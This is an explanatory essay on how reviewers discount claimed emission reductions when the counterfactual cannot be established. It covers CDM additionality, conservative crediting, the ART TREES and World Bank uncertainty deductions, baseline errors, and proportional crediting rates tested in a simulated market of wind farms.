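# Discounting Claimed Effort When the Counterfactual Cannot Be Established

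## What it means to discount a claim of effort

Governments, companies and project developers often report that they did more than they would otherwise have done, such as cutting emissions further than planned or holding back a product they could have sold. Outsiders can usually check what happened, but not the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the incentive or commitment under review. Reviewers can accept such a claim, reject it, or count only part of it, and the share they leave out is the discount. Most of the thinking about discounts comes from climate policy, but reviewers face much the same difficulty when an AI developer says it delayed or limited a system it could have released.

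A factory installs cleaner equipment, emits 3,000 tonnes of CO2 in a year, and claims a reduction of 1,000 tonnes because it says it would have emitted 4,000 without the equipment. Only the 3,000 figure can be confirmed, by reading a meter. A reviewer using a pass-fail test counts all 1,000 tonnes if they judge the reduction genuine, and none otherwise. A reviewer applying a 40% discount counts 600 tonnes, which is a crediting rate of 60%.

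Whether 600 is the right answer depends on what, if anything, is wrong with the claim. If the factory would have emitted 3,600 tonnes without the incentive, it exaggerated, and 600 is correct. If it was going to buy the equipment anyway to save fuel, the true figure is zero, and the discount still credits it with 600 tonnes too many. If the claim was accurate, the factory loses credit for 400 tonnes that it earned. If ten factories submit identical paperwork but only six needed the incentive, accepting every claim in full credits 10,000 tonnes when only 6,000 are real. A 40% discount credits the correct total of 6,000, but the 600 tonnes credited to each factory is wrong, because each one's true figure is either 1,000 or zero.

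### Credits, baselines and what a false credit costs

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of CO2-equivalent reduced or removed, and the buyer usually uses it to justify emitting a tonne elsewhere. Much of the argument about discounts developed around the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a crediting scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. Projects in developing countries earned credits that industrialised countries could count towards their targets. *Certified Emission Reductions Weights for Improved CDM Projects* (Francois and Hamaide, 2011) gives the expected total for 2008 to 2012 as more than 2.9 billion tonnes.

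*Net Mitigation through the CDM* (Vrolijk and Phillips 2013), a report for the Swedish Energy Agency, shows most clearly why such a scheme needs a counterfactual. If both countries in a trade have emission caps, the sale moves permission to emit from one to the other without changing the total. If the seller has no cap, each credit lets the buyer emit one more tonne, and the total stays the same only if the seller makes a matching cut. Somebody therefore has to estimate what the seller would have emitted without the project, and this estimate is called the baseline. The cut must also be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the incentive. Either requirement can fail without the other. For example, a project that needed the money can still have an inflated baseline.

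Over-crediting means issuing more credits than there were additional reductions. If buyers use each credit to emit one more tonne and the project goes ahead in any case, world emissions change by the number of credits used minus the additional reduction in tonnes.

| Additional reduction behind a claim of 1,000 tonnes | Change in world emissions, no discount | Change in world emissions, 40% discount |
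|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 0 | −400 |
| 600 tonnes | +400 | 0 |
| 0 tonnes | +1,000 | +600 |

Rejecting the claim avoids the bottom row, but it also stops projects in the top row that depended on the money. The harm from a false credit depends on how the credit is used. Vrolijk and Phillips mention a fund that reportedly bought credits and cancelled them, treating them only as a measure of results. A false credit in that fund's accounts would overstate its achievements but would not allow anyone to emit.

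An early report, summarised by the campaign group World Rainforest Movement, warned that credits for projects that would have happened anyway could raise global emissions by as much as 600 million tonnes of carbon (about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2) above the Kyoto target.

The CDM's defence was an additionality test, which each project either passed or failed. Developers had to show, for instance, that the project would not pay without credits, or that some barrier stood in its way. Climate Action Network International's *Views on possible improvements to emissions trading and the project-based mechanisms* (2009) called these arguments unverifiable. A developer can change a power plant's projected return by assuming a different tariff, most energy projects face some kind of barrier, and developers themselves often cannot identify what decided whether they went ahead. The same submission cites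 an estimate by Lambert Schneider, a German researcher, that roughly 60% of CDM projects were additional, which might be the source of a figure like 40% for the discount. Vrolijk and Phillips were less worried, pointing out that nearly one in five projects in the pipeline failed to reach registration and that a high-level panel had found no conclusive evidence of large numbers of non-additional projects.

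### What a discount can be for

In *Discounting offsets*, Kollmuss, Lazarus and Smith (2010) distinguish discounts that strengthen the environmental integrity of credits from discounts that favour certain project types or regions. Discounts of the first kind can correct several different problems, and people who argue about discounts often have different problems in mind.

The least controversial reason to discount a claim is measurement error. Engineers know how much CO2 a fuel gives off only within a range. Vrolijk and Phillips describe CDM rules that used the lower end of the 95% range for fuels burned in the baseline and the upper end for fuels burned by the project. Both choices reduce the gap between baseline and project emissions, and so the number of credits. Other rules applied a flat discount, such as 10% for one type of gas flare. Better data make this sort of discount smaller.

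A better meter doesn't make a doubtful baseline more reliable, though. Developers earn more credits when the baseline is higher, so they have a reason to exaggerate it. Discounting for this problem means treating the project as genuine but the claim as inflated, as with the factory that would really have emitted 3,600 tonnes.

The effort may also not have been additional at all. In that case the discount works as collective insurance, in which every project gives up some credits to cover the non-additional ones. Butzengeiger-Geyer, Castro and colleagues (2010), in *Options for utilizing the CDM for global emission reductions*, a study for the German Federal Environment Agency, accept that this may compensate for non-additional projects but say it will not deter developers from submitting them. That seems right, because a developer who was going to build the plant anyway has no extra cost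 to recover and still gains from receiving 600 credits. The study also leaves open whether the number of such projects would fall, since a discount that makes credits scarcer also raises their price.

Stored carbon may also be released later, a separate problem called reversal, as when a forest burns years after its owner sold the credits. Some accounting methods therefore count a tonne stored for a limited time as a fraction of a permanent reduction. *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions* (*Carbon Management*, 2023) rejects these methods because long-term warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, and a tonne released late still adds to the total. This objection is strong when storage is sure to end, but weaker against a discount for a 10% risk that otherwise permanent storage fails, since the credits withheld across many forests could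 cover the expected losses.

A government might also want a discount when nothing is wrong with the credits. Perfect offsetting leaves world emissions unchanged, so crediting only part of each reduction leaves the rest as a net benefit to the atmosphere. Vrolijk and Phillips stress that this purpose is unrelated to uncertainty or non-additionality, and they assume that registered projects are additional.

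Finally, discounts can steer money or share out burdens. The study for the German agency gives an example in which the discount for a group of developing countries depends on its wealth and emissions:

discount = 1 − 2 / (*e* + *y*)

Here *e* is the group's emissions per person divided by the figure for all developing countries, and *y* is the same ratio for income per person. For the richest group, which includes Singapore and South Korea, *e* is about 5.0 and *y* about 4.8, so the discount is 80%. The discount is 32% for the group that includes China and Brazil. For India and the poorest countries, the formula gives a negative number, so the study sets the discount at zero. The 80% discount would apply to a South Korean wind farm even if no one doubted that it cut emissions.

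A discount must be larger if it is meant to produce a net benefit for the atmosphere as well as correct for over-crediting. If 60% of claimed tonnes are additional, a 40% discount cancels the over-crediting but leaves no net benefit. If governments also want a fifth of the real reductions left uncredited to benefit the atmosphere, they can credit only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the claims, a discount of 52%.

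Francois and Hamaide's proposal has this problem. They started from the roughly 340 million credits a year that registered projects expected to earn as of December 2009. A 30% discount on projects in Brazil, India and China would remove 80 million credits, and doubling the credits for projects in all other developing countries would add back 73 million. That leaves what they call an atmospheric benefit of 7 million tonnes. But the benefit disappears if a little over 2% of the original 340 million tonnes were not additional, and they report that several observers doubted the additionality of a significant number of projects.

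### Cutting at issuance or at use

Francois and Hamaide distinguish discounts on the supply side, when the regulator issues credits, from discounts on the demand side, when a buyer uses them. With a 10% discount at issuance, a project that cuts 100 tonnes receives 90 credits. With a discount at use, the project receives all 100, but the buyer can apply only some of them to its target and must cancel the rest. At a 50% discount, the buyer cancels one credit for every credit it uses. At a discount *d*, it needs 1/(1 − *d*) credits for each tonne counted toward its target, or about 1.67 at 40%.

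Discounting credits at issuance or at use gives the same tonnage, but a discount at issuance needs agreement among the parties to the UN climate convention. Once they agree, the CDM's Executive Board issues fewer credits and everyone faces the same rule. A single government can impose a discount at use, as a climate bill that passed the US House of Representatives in 2009 would have done, and can apply it to credits that already exist. But different buyers may choose different discounts, which distorts prices and makes it harder to link carbon markets. Vrolijk and Phillips add that traders would lose the basic convention that "a tonne is a tonne".

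Regulators can also apply the discount earlier, at registration, by setting the baseline below their best estimate. The withheld credits are then never issued, so nobody can say afterwards how large the discount was. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues see a tactical advantage in this, because developers can easily work out what an open discount will cost them and lobby against it, whereas a complicated baseline formula hides the loss. They concede that such complexity can also hide loopholes. An open discount is clearly better for anyone who later has to check whether it was the right size.

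Wherever the discount is applied, someone may still use the uncredited tonnes to offset other emissions. If the factory's country has its own emission target, the 400 tonnes that earned no credits lower the emissions in its national accounts, so the country can emit 400 tonnes more elsewhere and still meet the target. Vrolijk and Phillips therefore argue that a net benefit needs explicit accounting on the host country's side too.

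### From Greenpeace to the UN talks

US regulators had already discounted offsets under the Clean Air Act to push power plants to cut their own pollution. For the CDM, Francois and Hamaide trace the idea of discounting to protect additionality to a briefing paper that Greenpeace wrote for UN talks in Bonn in 2000, *The Clean Development Mechanism: used by renewable energy or abused by coal & nuclear*. On this approach, the scheme should hold back enough credits overall to make up for the free riders that will get through whatever the rules. That requires an estimate of how many there are. In 2008 the economist Axel Michaelowa suggested that an independent team make this estimate at the end of each year, to set the discount for all credits issued in the next. Francois and Hamaide thought a discount that changed over time would scare off investors.

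Chung (2007), in *A CER discounting scheme could save climate change regime after 2012*, gave the discount another purpose. (CERs, or certified emission reductions, are the CDM's credits.) Chung considered it infeasible to impose targets on developing countries because their emissions were hard to predict and their industries were changing fast. Retiring some or all of the credits from projects those countries started themselves, instead of selling them, would produce a net global reduction without targets. To make the volumes worthwhile, Chung also wanted to relax the additionality criteria for projects. This conflicts with the Greenpeace idea, because looser criteria admit more free riders, and more of the discount is then needed to offset their credits. Climate Action Network International warned in 2009 that discounting would make the CDM's problems worse if it were used to justify weaker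 testing.

Others wanted to use discounting for additional purposes. In *Discounting the Clean Development Mechanism*, Schatz (2008) proposed that an expert panel set discounts according to the cost of each kind of emission reduction, because some industrial gases were very cheap to destroy and earned enormous numbers of credits. In the UN negotiations, the EU and South Korea supported discounting, while Australia and the Alliance of Small Island States opposed it.

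Schneider, whose 2009 article became the standard reference, mainly wanted discounting for its net benefit. The CDM "should go beyond pure compensation", he said in IPS's 2009 interview, *Wanted*. He was more guarded about additionality. Francois and Hamaide quote his conclusion that "discounting cannot replace the testing of additionality" and can only compensate for the tests' imperfections.

People who accept that the counterfactual is out of reach still disagree about what reviewers should do, and most of them hold one of four views:

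- Credit the safe lower estimate, meaning the amount that the data support even after allowing for error in the claimant's favour. UN reviewers worked in this spirit when they adjusted faulty national emission figures under the Kyoto Protocol.
- Credit the probability, so that a claim with a 60% chance of being additional earns 60% of its credits.
- Test first, and use a discount only for the errors that remain among the claims that pass.
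- Reject the numbers as arbitrary, because a reviewer who cannot observe the counterfactual has no way to show that the discount should be 40% and not 20%.

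## Crediting only the amount the data safely support

In the 2001 Marrakesh Accords, the governments that wrote the CDM's rules agreed that methods for counting reductions "should be conservative in order to prevent any overestimation of reductions". Neeff (2021) points out in *What is the risk of overestimating emission reductions from forests* that this conservativeness principle departs from normal practice in emissions accounting. National emission inventories follow guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, under which estimates should be neither systematically too high nor too low.

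People who hold the conservative view favor the low figure because they think crediting too much does more harm than crediting too little, not because they think it is the most likely figure. If a reviewer credits a tonne in error, the buyer can emit a tonne that nothing offsets. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a tonne, the developer only loses the price of a credit. So the reviewer should credit an amount near the low end of the error range, and accept that most honest claimants will get less than they earned.

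How low depends on how unequal the two harms are. Suppose that overstating a reduction by a tonne does *k* times as much harm as understating it by a tonne, and let *p* be the chance that the credited amount is already too high. Crediting one more tonne then adds an expected harm of *k* × *p* and avoids an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The two balance when

*p* = 1 / (1 + *k*)

If overstating the amount is as harmful as understating it, the reviewer should credit the middle estimate, which has a 50% chance of being too high. A reviewer who thinks overstating is three times as harmful should accept a 25% chance. A 5% chance is justified only if overstating is nineteen times as harmful, which is hard to defend if the discount also stops worthwhile projects from going ahead.

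### From an error range to a deduction

A forest agency can't weigh every tree, so it measures the trees in, say, 200 plots and scales up the result. A different 200 plots would have given a slightly different total, and the spread of totals from repeated sampling shows how far off a single estimate could be.

Statisticians describe such a spread with percentiles. The 30th percentile is the value that 30% of the results fall below. A 90% confidence interval normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and half its length is called the half-width. A claim of 1,000 tonnes with a half-width of 30% therefore has an interval from 700 to 1,300 tonnes. Strictly, the 90% means that if the agency repeated the whole survey many times, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true value. Crediting rules use it more loosely to mean a 90% chance that the true value lies inside this particular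 interval.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each percentile lies a fixed number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the middle. The 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the middle and the 30th is 0.524 below. For the claim of 1,000 tonnes, the 5th percentile is 700 tonnes, which is 300 below the middle, so one standard deviation is 300 / 1.645, or about 182.4 tonnes. The 30th percentile is therefore 1,000 − 0.524 × 182.4, or about 904 tonnes.

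The same data can therefore support a discount of 30% or 9.6%, depending on whether the reviewer accepts a 5% or a 30% risk of crediting too much. Schemes vary widely in the risk they accept. Neeff reports 5% under the Verified Carbon Standard, a large voluntary scheme run by the non-profit Verra, and 25% in the corrections that UN reviewers made to national inventories under the Kyoto Protocol. ERS's *Uncertainty & Conservativeness*, from a standard for ecosystem restoration, uses the lower bound of a 95% interval, which leaves a risk of 2.5%.

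Reductions are harder to measure than emissions, because a reduction is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Say a country's baseline is 10 million tonnes a year and its emissions are 7 million, each with a half-width of 20%. In absolute terms the half-widths are *a* = 2 million and *b* = 1.4 million tonnes. The half-width of the difference is

√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two errors. They tend to go the same way, because the agency uses the same figure for carbon per hectare in both, and in Neeff's scenario *ρ* is 0.4. The result is about 1.9 million tonnes, or 64% of the 3 million claimed. If the country had cut its emissions by only 1 million tonnes, the half-width would be about 209% of the claim.

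Those inputs are realistic. Neeff examined 18 countries in a World Bank forest programme and found that more than half reported historical emissions with a half-width of 10% to 30%. Most of them planned to cut emissions by 10% to 40%.

### Two rules for forest credits

The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issues credits to whole countries and provinces for protecting forests. (REDD+ is the UN framework for rewarding developing countries that do so.) Its standard is called TREES, and the uncertainty deduction in version 2.0, from 2021, is

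deduction = 0.524417 × half-width / 1.645006

with the half-width of the 90% interval expressed as a share of the estimate. Dividing by 1.645 converts the half-width into a standard deviation, and multiplying by 0.524 gives the distance down to the 30th percentile. A half-width of 30% thus produces a deduction of 9.6%, and ART accepts a 30% risk of overstating each claim. By the formula for *p*, that is the right choice if overstating is about 2.3 times as harmful as understating.

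According to the online course *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*, the country has to run a Monte Carlo simulation to find the half-width. The country draws each input at random from that input's error range, recalculates the total, repeats this at least 10,000 times, and takes the interval from the results.

Rainforest Foundation US reports that ART released version 3.0 in June 2026, so the figures here describe the earlier version. The 2025 draft of version 3.0 seems to have kept the formula. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, objected that a risk factor in the draft appeared to shrink the deduction by more than two thirds, which matches the factor of 0.524 / 1.645, or about 0.32. They wanted ART to deduct the full half-width of the 90% or 95% confidence interval, as they say most other crediting programmes do.

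The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which pays countries for similar reductions, sets its deduction in steps instead of using a continuous formula. The deduction is zero for a half-width of up to 15%, 4% for one up to 30%, 8% for one up to 60%, 12% for one up to 100%, and 15% for anything wider.

| Half-width of the 90% interval | Deduction under ART TREES 2.0 | Deduction under the World Bank's steps | Deduction if only the lower end counts |
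|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 8% | 50% |
| 64% | 20.4% | 12% | 64% |
| 120% | 38.3% | 15% | 100% |

The country that claimed 3 million tonnes, with an interval half-width of 64%, would get about 2.39 million credits from ART. The World Bank would recognise 2.64 million tonnes. A reviewer who used the lower end of the interval would count 1.08 million.

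Under the World Bank's steps, the risk of overstating also rises as the data get worse. At a half-width of 64%, the 12% deduction leaves a risk of about 38%. At a half-width of 200%, the deduction is only 15% and the risk is about 45%, hardly better than crediting the middle estimate. This rising risk is hard to reconcile with the conservativeness principle, although the low deductions do keep countries with poor data in the programme.

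Guyana, for example, reported reductions of 40.9 million tonnes for 2016 to 2020. The auditor's report, Aster Global's *TREES Verification Opinion* (2022), records an uncertainty deduction of 5.4 million tonnes, or 13.2%, and a further 5% set aside in case the forest is lost later. That left about 33.5 million credits.

Neeff doubts that such deductions are always necessary. If one country's estimate is too high by chance and another's is too low, the errors partly cancel, while the deductions add up. Suppose each programme's deduction leaves a one-in-three risk of overstating. In a group of ten similar programmes, the chance that more than half are overstated is only about 7%, and with twenty, about 4%. A buyer who cares about the total is then almost certain to undercount it, and forest programmes lose income for no good reason. The argument seems right for random measurement error, but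 it depends on the errors being as likely to go one way as the other.

### Whether better measurement follows

Supporters also say that uncertainty deductions give claimants a reason to measure better. Under the ART formula, cutting the half-width by half also halves the deduction. This would have earned Guyana another 2.7 million credits over the five years. ART also lets a country recover credits if its cumulative uncertainty falls during a crediting period of several years, according to *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*. The reward for better measurement is much smaller under the World Bank's steps. If the country with the 3 million tonne claim cut its half-width from 64% to 31%, its deduction would fall from 12% to 8%, a gain of 120,000 tonnes, but it would gain nothing by going from 200% to 101%.

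There is little evidence that discounts lead to better data. Neeff says only that they "may" encourage it. Guyana's deduction rose after the first period. Aster Global's *TREES Verification Opinion* (2023) shows that 1.34 million of the 8.93 million tonnes claimed for 2021 were withheld, or 15.0%. By the formula, Guyana's half-width had grown from about 41% to 47%. One further year in one country can't settle the question, but it doesn't show an improvement.

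In Neeff's survey, some countries in the World Bank programme chose not to report their uncertainty for changes within standing forest, such as degradation, and took the maximum discount instead, presumably because measuring would have cost them more. However, countries in the programme analyse their errors more carefully than countries do in their ordinary forest reports to the UN, where many report uncertainty only partly or not at all. The discount may not be the reason, since the programme's countries also get technical help, detailed instructions and an audit, any of which could explain the difference.

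### A precise estimate against the wrong baseline

All these calculations measure error in a reduction from a given baseline. For most countries, ART sets the baseline at average emissions over the previous five years. In its *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Unit Programme Change Notification Form*, ART told ICAO, the UN aviation agency, that this baseline also addresses additionality, because only reductions below the historical level earn credits. The uncertainty deduction covers errors in areas and in carbon per hectare, but not the chance that deforestation would have fallen anyway.

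Suppose a province has been losing 10,000 hectares of forest a year, and clearing each hectare releases 400 tonnes of CO2, so its baseline is 4 million tonnes a year. Beef prices drop and ranchers clear only 5,000 hectares. The provincial government has done nothing. Satellite images give the areas almost exactly, and field teams have measured the carbon stocks to within 5%. Since the same figure for carbon per hectare applies to both periods, the reduction of 2 million tonnes is also accurate to within 5%.

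The interval, from 1.9 to 2.1 million tonnes, is far above the additional reduction, which is zero. ART's formula deducts 1.6% and credits 1.97 million tonnes. The World Bank's steps deduct nothing. A reviewer who counts only the lower end of the interval still accepts 1.9 million.

Better data make this worse. With a half-width of 60%, ART would have deducted 19.1% and credited 1.62 million tonnes. Better field teams would have earned the province 350,000 more credits for a reduction it had no part in.

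Neeff acknowledges that an estimate can be precise and still wrong, and that discounts for random error do not correct systematic error. Schneider and colleagues go further and argue that the ART draft left out the largest uncertainty, whether past deforestation would have continued at the same level. In a preliminary analysis of historical data, they found that a province's or country's average deforestation over five years is often a poor predictor of the next five.

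Baseline errors also don't cancel across a group, so Neeff's argument from cancelling errors fails for them. Suppose two provinces each have a baseline of 4 million tonnes and no forest policy. If emissions drift down to 3 million in one and up to 5 million in the other, the total hasn't changed, but the first province can claim a million credits while the second owes nothing. Schneider and colleagues expect this to inflate the total number of credits, especially because ART's draft let countries choose a starting date up to four years in the past, after they had seen which way their emissions went.

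The problem is worse for countries that still have most of their forest and lose little of it each year. Their past emissions are so low that they could hardly earn credits by reducing them, so ART lets them raise the baseline by up to 0.05% of their total forest carbon, on the assumption that deforestation would otherwise rise. ART also treats their reductions as automatically additional. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Teo and colleagues of 310 such countries and regions, which found that deforestation had fallen below its historical rate in 43% of them. All of Guyana's credits from 2016 to 2021 came through this route. Guyana's forest may well have been under threat, so the credits aren't necessarily false, but the 13.2% deduction does nothing to establish whether it was.

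### Putting the counterfactual into the range

Defenders of the conservative view can reply that people have built the range wrongly, and that it should include any uncertainty in the baseline. The simplest way to do this is to calculate the baseline by several methods, such as a plain average, a trend line and a model of what drives deforestation, and use the lowest result. Neeff lists this as a standard conservative choice.

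Schneider and colleagues propose a deduction based on how much emissions have fluctuated from one five-year period to the next. Suppose that in 95% of comparable provinces without a forest programme, emissions in one period were within 40% of the previous period's average. The baseline for the province with falling beef prices would then be cut by 40%, from 4 million tonnes to 2.4 million. The province would still receive 0.4 million credits it had not earned, but that is far fewer than the nearly 2 million it would receive without the deduction. The deduction can also deny credits to provinces that really did reduce their emissions. A province that achieved a 30% cut through honest policing would emit 2.8 million tonnes, which is above the lowered baseline, so it would earn nothing.

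Another option is to observe something close to the counterfactual. Verra's *VM0045 Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories* bases its baseline on similar forest plots already tracked by the national inventory. If timber prices fall, logging should fall on those plots too, and the baseline will change accordingly. An uncertainty deduction can properly account for the plots' sampling error. But the project's owner may still differ from the owners of the matched plots in some way that no inventory records, such as having already decided to stop logging.

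The same difficulty limits the method based on past fluctuations. It estimates how often baselines go wrong among provinces in general, but a government that knows its ranching industry is shrinking is more likely to sign up than one that expects a boom. The risk of over-crediting is therefore higher among participating provinces than the 95% figure implies. Combining several models helps only if they can be wrong in different ways, and models fitted to the same few years of data may all miss the same change in prices.

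On paper, the main quality benchmarks already require reviewers to count this uncertainty. According to Schneider and colleagues, those that require attention to every source of uncertainty, in assumptions and methods as well as data, include the UN's new Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism and the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which awards a quality label to crediting methods. They add that the UN mechanism requires a 95% confidence level when a baseline relies on historical emissions.

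In its 2026 decisions on TREES 2.0, ICVCM relied less on deductions than this suggests. For credits from new forest growth, ICVCM (2026) told auditors to check that sampling is either demonstrably conservative or accurate with all potential sources of uncertainty captured. That rule concerns data, but for the countries with raised baselines, ICVCM added a check on the counterfactual itself. Whenever one of these countries renews its crediting period, auditors must assess whether its evidence confirms a significant threat of rising emissions. They judge whether the threat is real, rather than widening the error range or applying a larger discount. In its observations on the method, ICVCM lists additionality among its concerns, along with quantification and permanence, and it made its approval conditional on changes like this one.

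A low percentile also works badly for this kind of doubt because it turns the rule back into a pass-fail test, with the pass mark at whatever risk the reviewer tolerates. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that all of a project's 1,000 tonnes are additional and a 40% chance that none are. The lowest 40% of possible outcomes are then zero, so the 30th percentile is zero and the project gets no credit. If the chance of non-additionality were 25%, the 30th percentile would be 1,000 tonnes and the project would get full credit. To give partial credit for this kind of doubt, the reviewer has to use the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, which is 600 tonnes for the first project.

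## Crediting in proportion to the chance that the effort was additional

People who favour proportional crediting accept that the figure for any single project will be wrong, because they care about the total. Insurers similarly charge every driver a premium without knowing who will crash.

They also object that a pass-fail verdict discards some of what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who is 55% sure that a project is additional and one who is 95% sure must both write "additional", and both projects then get full credit. Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues (2025), in *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets*, call the choice between 0% and 100% an "artificial dilemma", since regulators only ever make a probabilistic judgment from incomplete information. A pass mark also rewards small lies, because a developer whose project would narrowly fail the test can win all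 of its credits by slightly understating the expected profit.

### When the books balance

Suppose developers claim *N* tonnes in total, a share *a* of those tonnes is additional, and the regulator applies the same crediting rate *b* to every claim. The regulator issues *bN* credits, and buyers use each one to emit another tonne. The additional reductions come to *aN* tonnes. If every developer still takes part despite the discount, world emissions change by

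*bN* − *aN* = (*b* − *a*)*N*

Net emissions therefore stay the same when *b* equals *a* and fall when *b* is lower. If 10,000 tonnes are claimed, 60% of them are additional and the crediting rate is 50%, the regulator issues 5,000 credits against 6,000 tonnes of real reductions.

A regulator who sets the wrong crediting rate can still do better than one who accepts every claim. If only 30% of the 10,000 tonnes are additional, crediting 50% of them raises emissions by 2,000 tonnes, while crediting all of them raises emissions by 7,000.

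The share *a* is a share of tonnes, not of projects, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose nine wind farms claim 100 tonnes each and a large dam claims 900. If only the dam would have gone ahead anyway, 90% of the projects are additional but only 50% of the tonnes are. Inflated baselines also lower *a*. If 70% of the claimed tonnes come from projects that needed the money, but a fifth of those tonnes result from inflated baselines, *a* is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

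The insurance argument also works only for a large group of projects that are unlikely to all turn out non-additional together. With 100 projects of equal size, each with an independent 60% chance of being additional, the number that are additional will be between about 50 and 70 in 95% of cases. With ten projects, it could easily be anywhere from three to nine. But projects of the same kind are rarely independent. If a government raises the price it pays for wind power, every planned wind farm may become profitable at once, and the additional share could fall from 60% to nearly zero.

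The condition that everyone still takes part is the most doubtful, because a lower reward may drive out projects that depend on it, which would reduce *a*.

### One rate for each type of project

A regulator who can't estimate the chance that a single project is additional might still be able to estimate it for a type of project. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues illustrated this for the CDM with three categories that Schneider drew up in 2007, based on how much credits matter to a project's income. A factory that destroys HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, earns only credits for this, so it is very unlikely to do it without them. A company that captures methane and uses it has some other income. A wind farm earns most of its income from selling electricity, and credits add only a little.

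They then added a second discount that depends on how much a project contributes to sustainable development in the host country. Projects with high development benefits lose no further credits, those with medium benefits lose a third of their remaining credits, and those with low benefits lose two thirds.

| Project type | Discount for doubtful additionality | Total discount with medium development benefits | Total discount with low development benefits |
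|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, nitrous oxide or methane | 5% | 37% | 68% |
| Capturing methane and using it | 30% | 53% | 77% |
| Renewable energy, energy efficiency, switching fuels | 50% | 67% | 83% |

A landfill operator who burns off methane in a flare is in the top row, with medium development benefits. The first discount leaves 95% of the claim and the second leaves two thirds of that, so the crediting rate is 0.95 × 2/3, or about 63%. The operator gets about 630 credits for every 1,000 tonnes claimed. This calculation multiplies the crediting rates, although Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues describe it as multiplying the discounts. Multiplying the discounts, 5% and 33%, would give a total discount of less than 2%.

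Only the first discount reflects the chance that a project is additional, and the second, for poor development benefits, counteracts it. An HFC-23 project gets a discount of 68%, about the same as the 67% for an ordinary wind farm, although Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues consider such gas projects the most clearly additional in the scheme. They warn that a heavy discount for poor development benefits could put these projects out of business. A regulator who wants to reward development would do better to keep that discount separate, so everyone can see how much of the total reflects doubt about additionality.

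Sorting by type also ignores differences within each type. A wind farm on a windy coast next to a city gets the same 50% discount as one in a remote valley with a weak grid connection, although the first is much more likely to be profitable without help. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues concede that discounting by type does not improve additionality in such cases, and suggest that excluding doubtful types may work better.

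They offered the 5%, 30% and 50% as examples, not estimates. To get real figures, they suggest looking at how many projects of each type the CDM's Executive Board registered, reviewed and rejected. Such records are easy to collect, but they don't show what share of the registered projects was non-additional. The regulator needs that share, because rejected projects receive no credits and so can't cause over-crediting. A low rejection rate might mean either that the applicants were honest or that the board was lax.

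### Resetting the rate every year

Any fixed rate will become outdated as technologies get cheaper and governments change their policies. Michaelowa's 2008 proposal addresses this by resetting the rate every year. As Francois and Hamaide describe it, an independent team would estimate what percentage of the credits projected up to the end of the Kyoto commitment period came from non-additional projects, and that percentage would be the next year's discount. The team would count credits rather than projects, so a large dam would affect the discount more than a small wind farm, as the break-even rule requires.

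Suppose the team estimates the non-additional share at 40% at the end of one year. A project that cuts 1,000 tonnes the next year gets 600 credits. During that year turbines become cheaper, so more wind farms would pay for themselves without credits, and the team raises its estimate to 55%. The same project then gets 450 credits the following year for the same reduction. The discount is always a year behind, so if the true share had already reached 55% in the year the project got 600 credits, the regulator issued 150 credits too many for every 1,000 tonnes claimed that year.

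Francois and Hamaide point out that estimating the share would be hard and slow. They also object that a single discount for everyone gives developers no reason to look for projects that are more likely to be additional. A developer who depends on credits loses income whenever more free riders join the scheme, and can do nothing about it.

Their worry about scaring off investors seems especially serious when the discount applies to projects that already exist. A developer decides whether to invest before construction starts, so that is when the prospect of credits can make a difference. Once a wind farm is operating, a new discount changes the owner's income but not whether the project was additional. A regulator could avoid the problem by letting each project keep the rate that applied when it registered. Investors would then know what rate to expect, but any mistake in an early rate would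 last for years.

### A simulated market of wind farms

Ruan and colleagues propose a separate, regularly updated rate for each combination of project type and host country, such as wind power in China. The regulator would publish a positive list of project categories that qualify automatically, with a crediting rate for each. Developers would only have to show that their project belongs to a listed category. Because nobody would examine a project's finances, developers would gain nothing by misreporting them.

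The regulator would revise the list and the rates after important changes, such as a new subsidy or climate target. Keeping them current is difficult. The supplement to *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon credits* mentions that Verra and another certifier, Gold Standard, stopped accepting grid-connected renewable projects in most countries because these generally weren't additional. The CDM still had such projects on one of its positive lists.

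Nobody can check which real projects were additional, so Ruan and colleagues simulated a market in which they knew the answer. They created a pool of artificial projects modelled on 1,614 Chinese wind farms from the CDM's records. Each had an investment cost, a quantity and price of credits, and two internal rates of return (the yearly return on the money invested), one with income from credits and one without.

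Investors in the model want a return of at least 8%. A project is additional if its return is below 8% without credits and at least 8% with them. If it reaches 8% without credits, it is non-additional, and if it falls short even with them, nobody builds it. Developers choose whether to build and whether to apply for credits based on what earns them the most. They also tell the regulator that their return without credits is lower than it is.

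Under the existing regime, the regulator accepts or rejects each application, and the chance of acceptance falls as the project's true return rises. Ruan and colleagues tried four grades of regulator:

- A random regulator gives every project the same chance of acceptance, whatever its return.
- A lenient and inaccurate regulator makes mistakes in both directions when a project is close to the 8% line, but more often accepts a bad project than rejects a good one.
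- An inaccurate but unbiased regulator makes both mistakes equally often.
- An accurate and unbiased regulator hardly ever makes a mistake, so developers of non-additional projects stop applying.

They considered the lenient and inaccurate regulator the most realistic, since the CDM had accepted about 94% of the Chinese wind projects that applied. They assumed that the share of additional projects was 50%, because a study of Indian wind farms had found slightly more than half of the accepted projects non-additional. They also set the crediting rate at 0.5.

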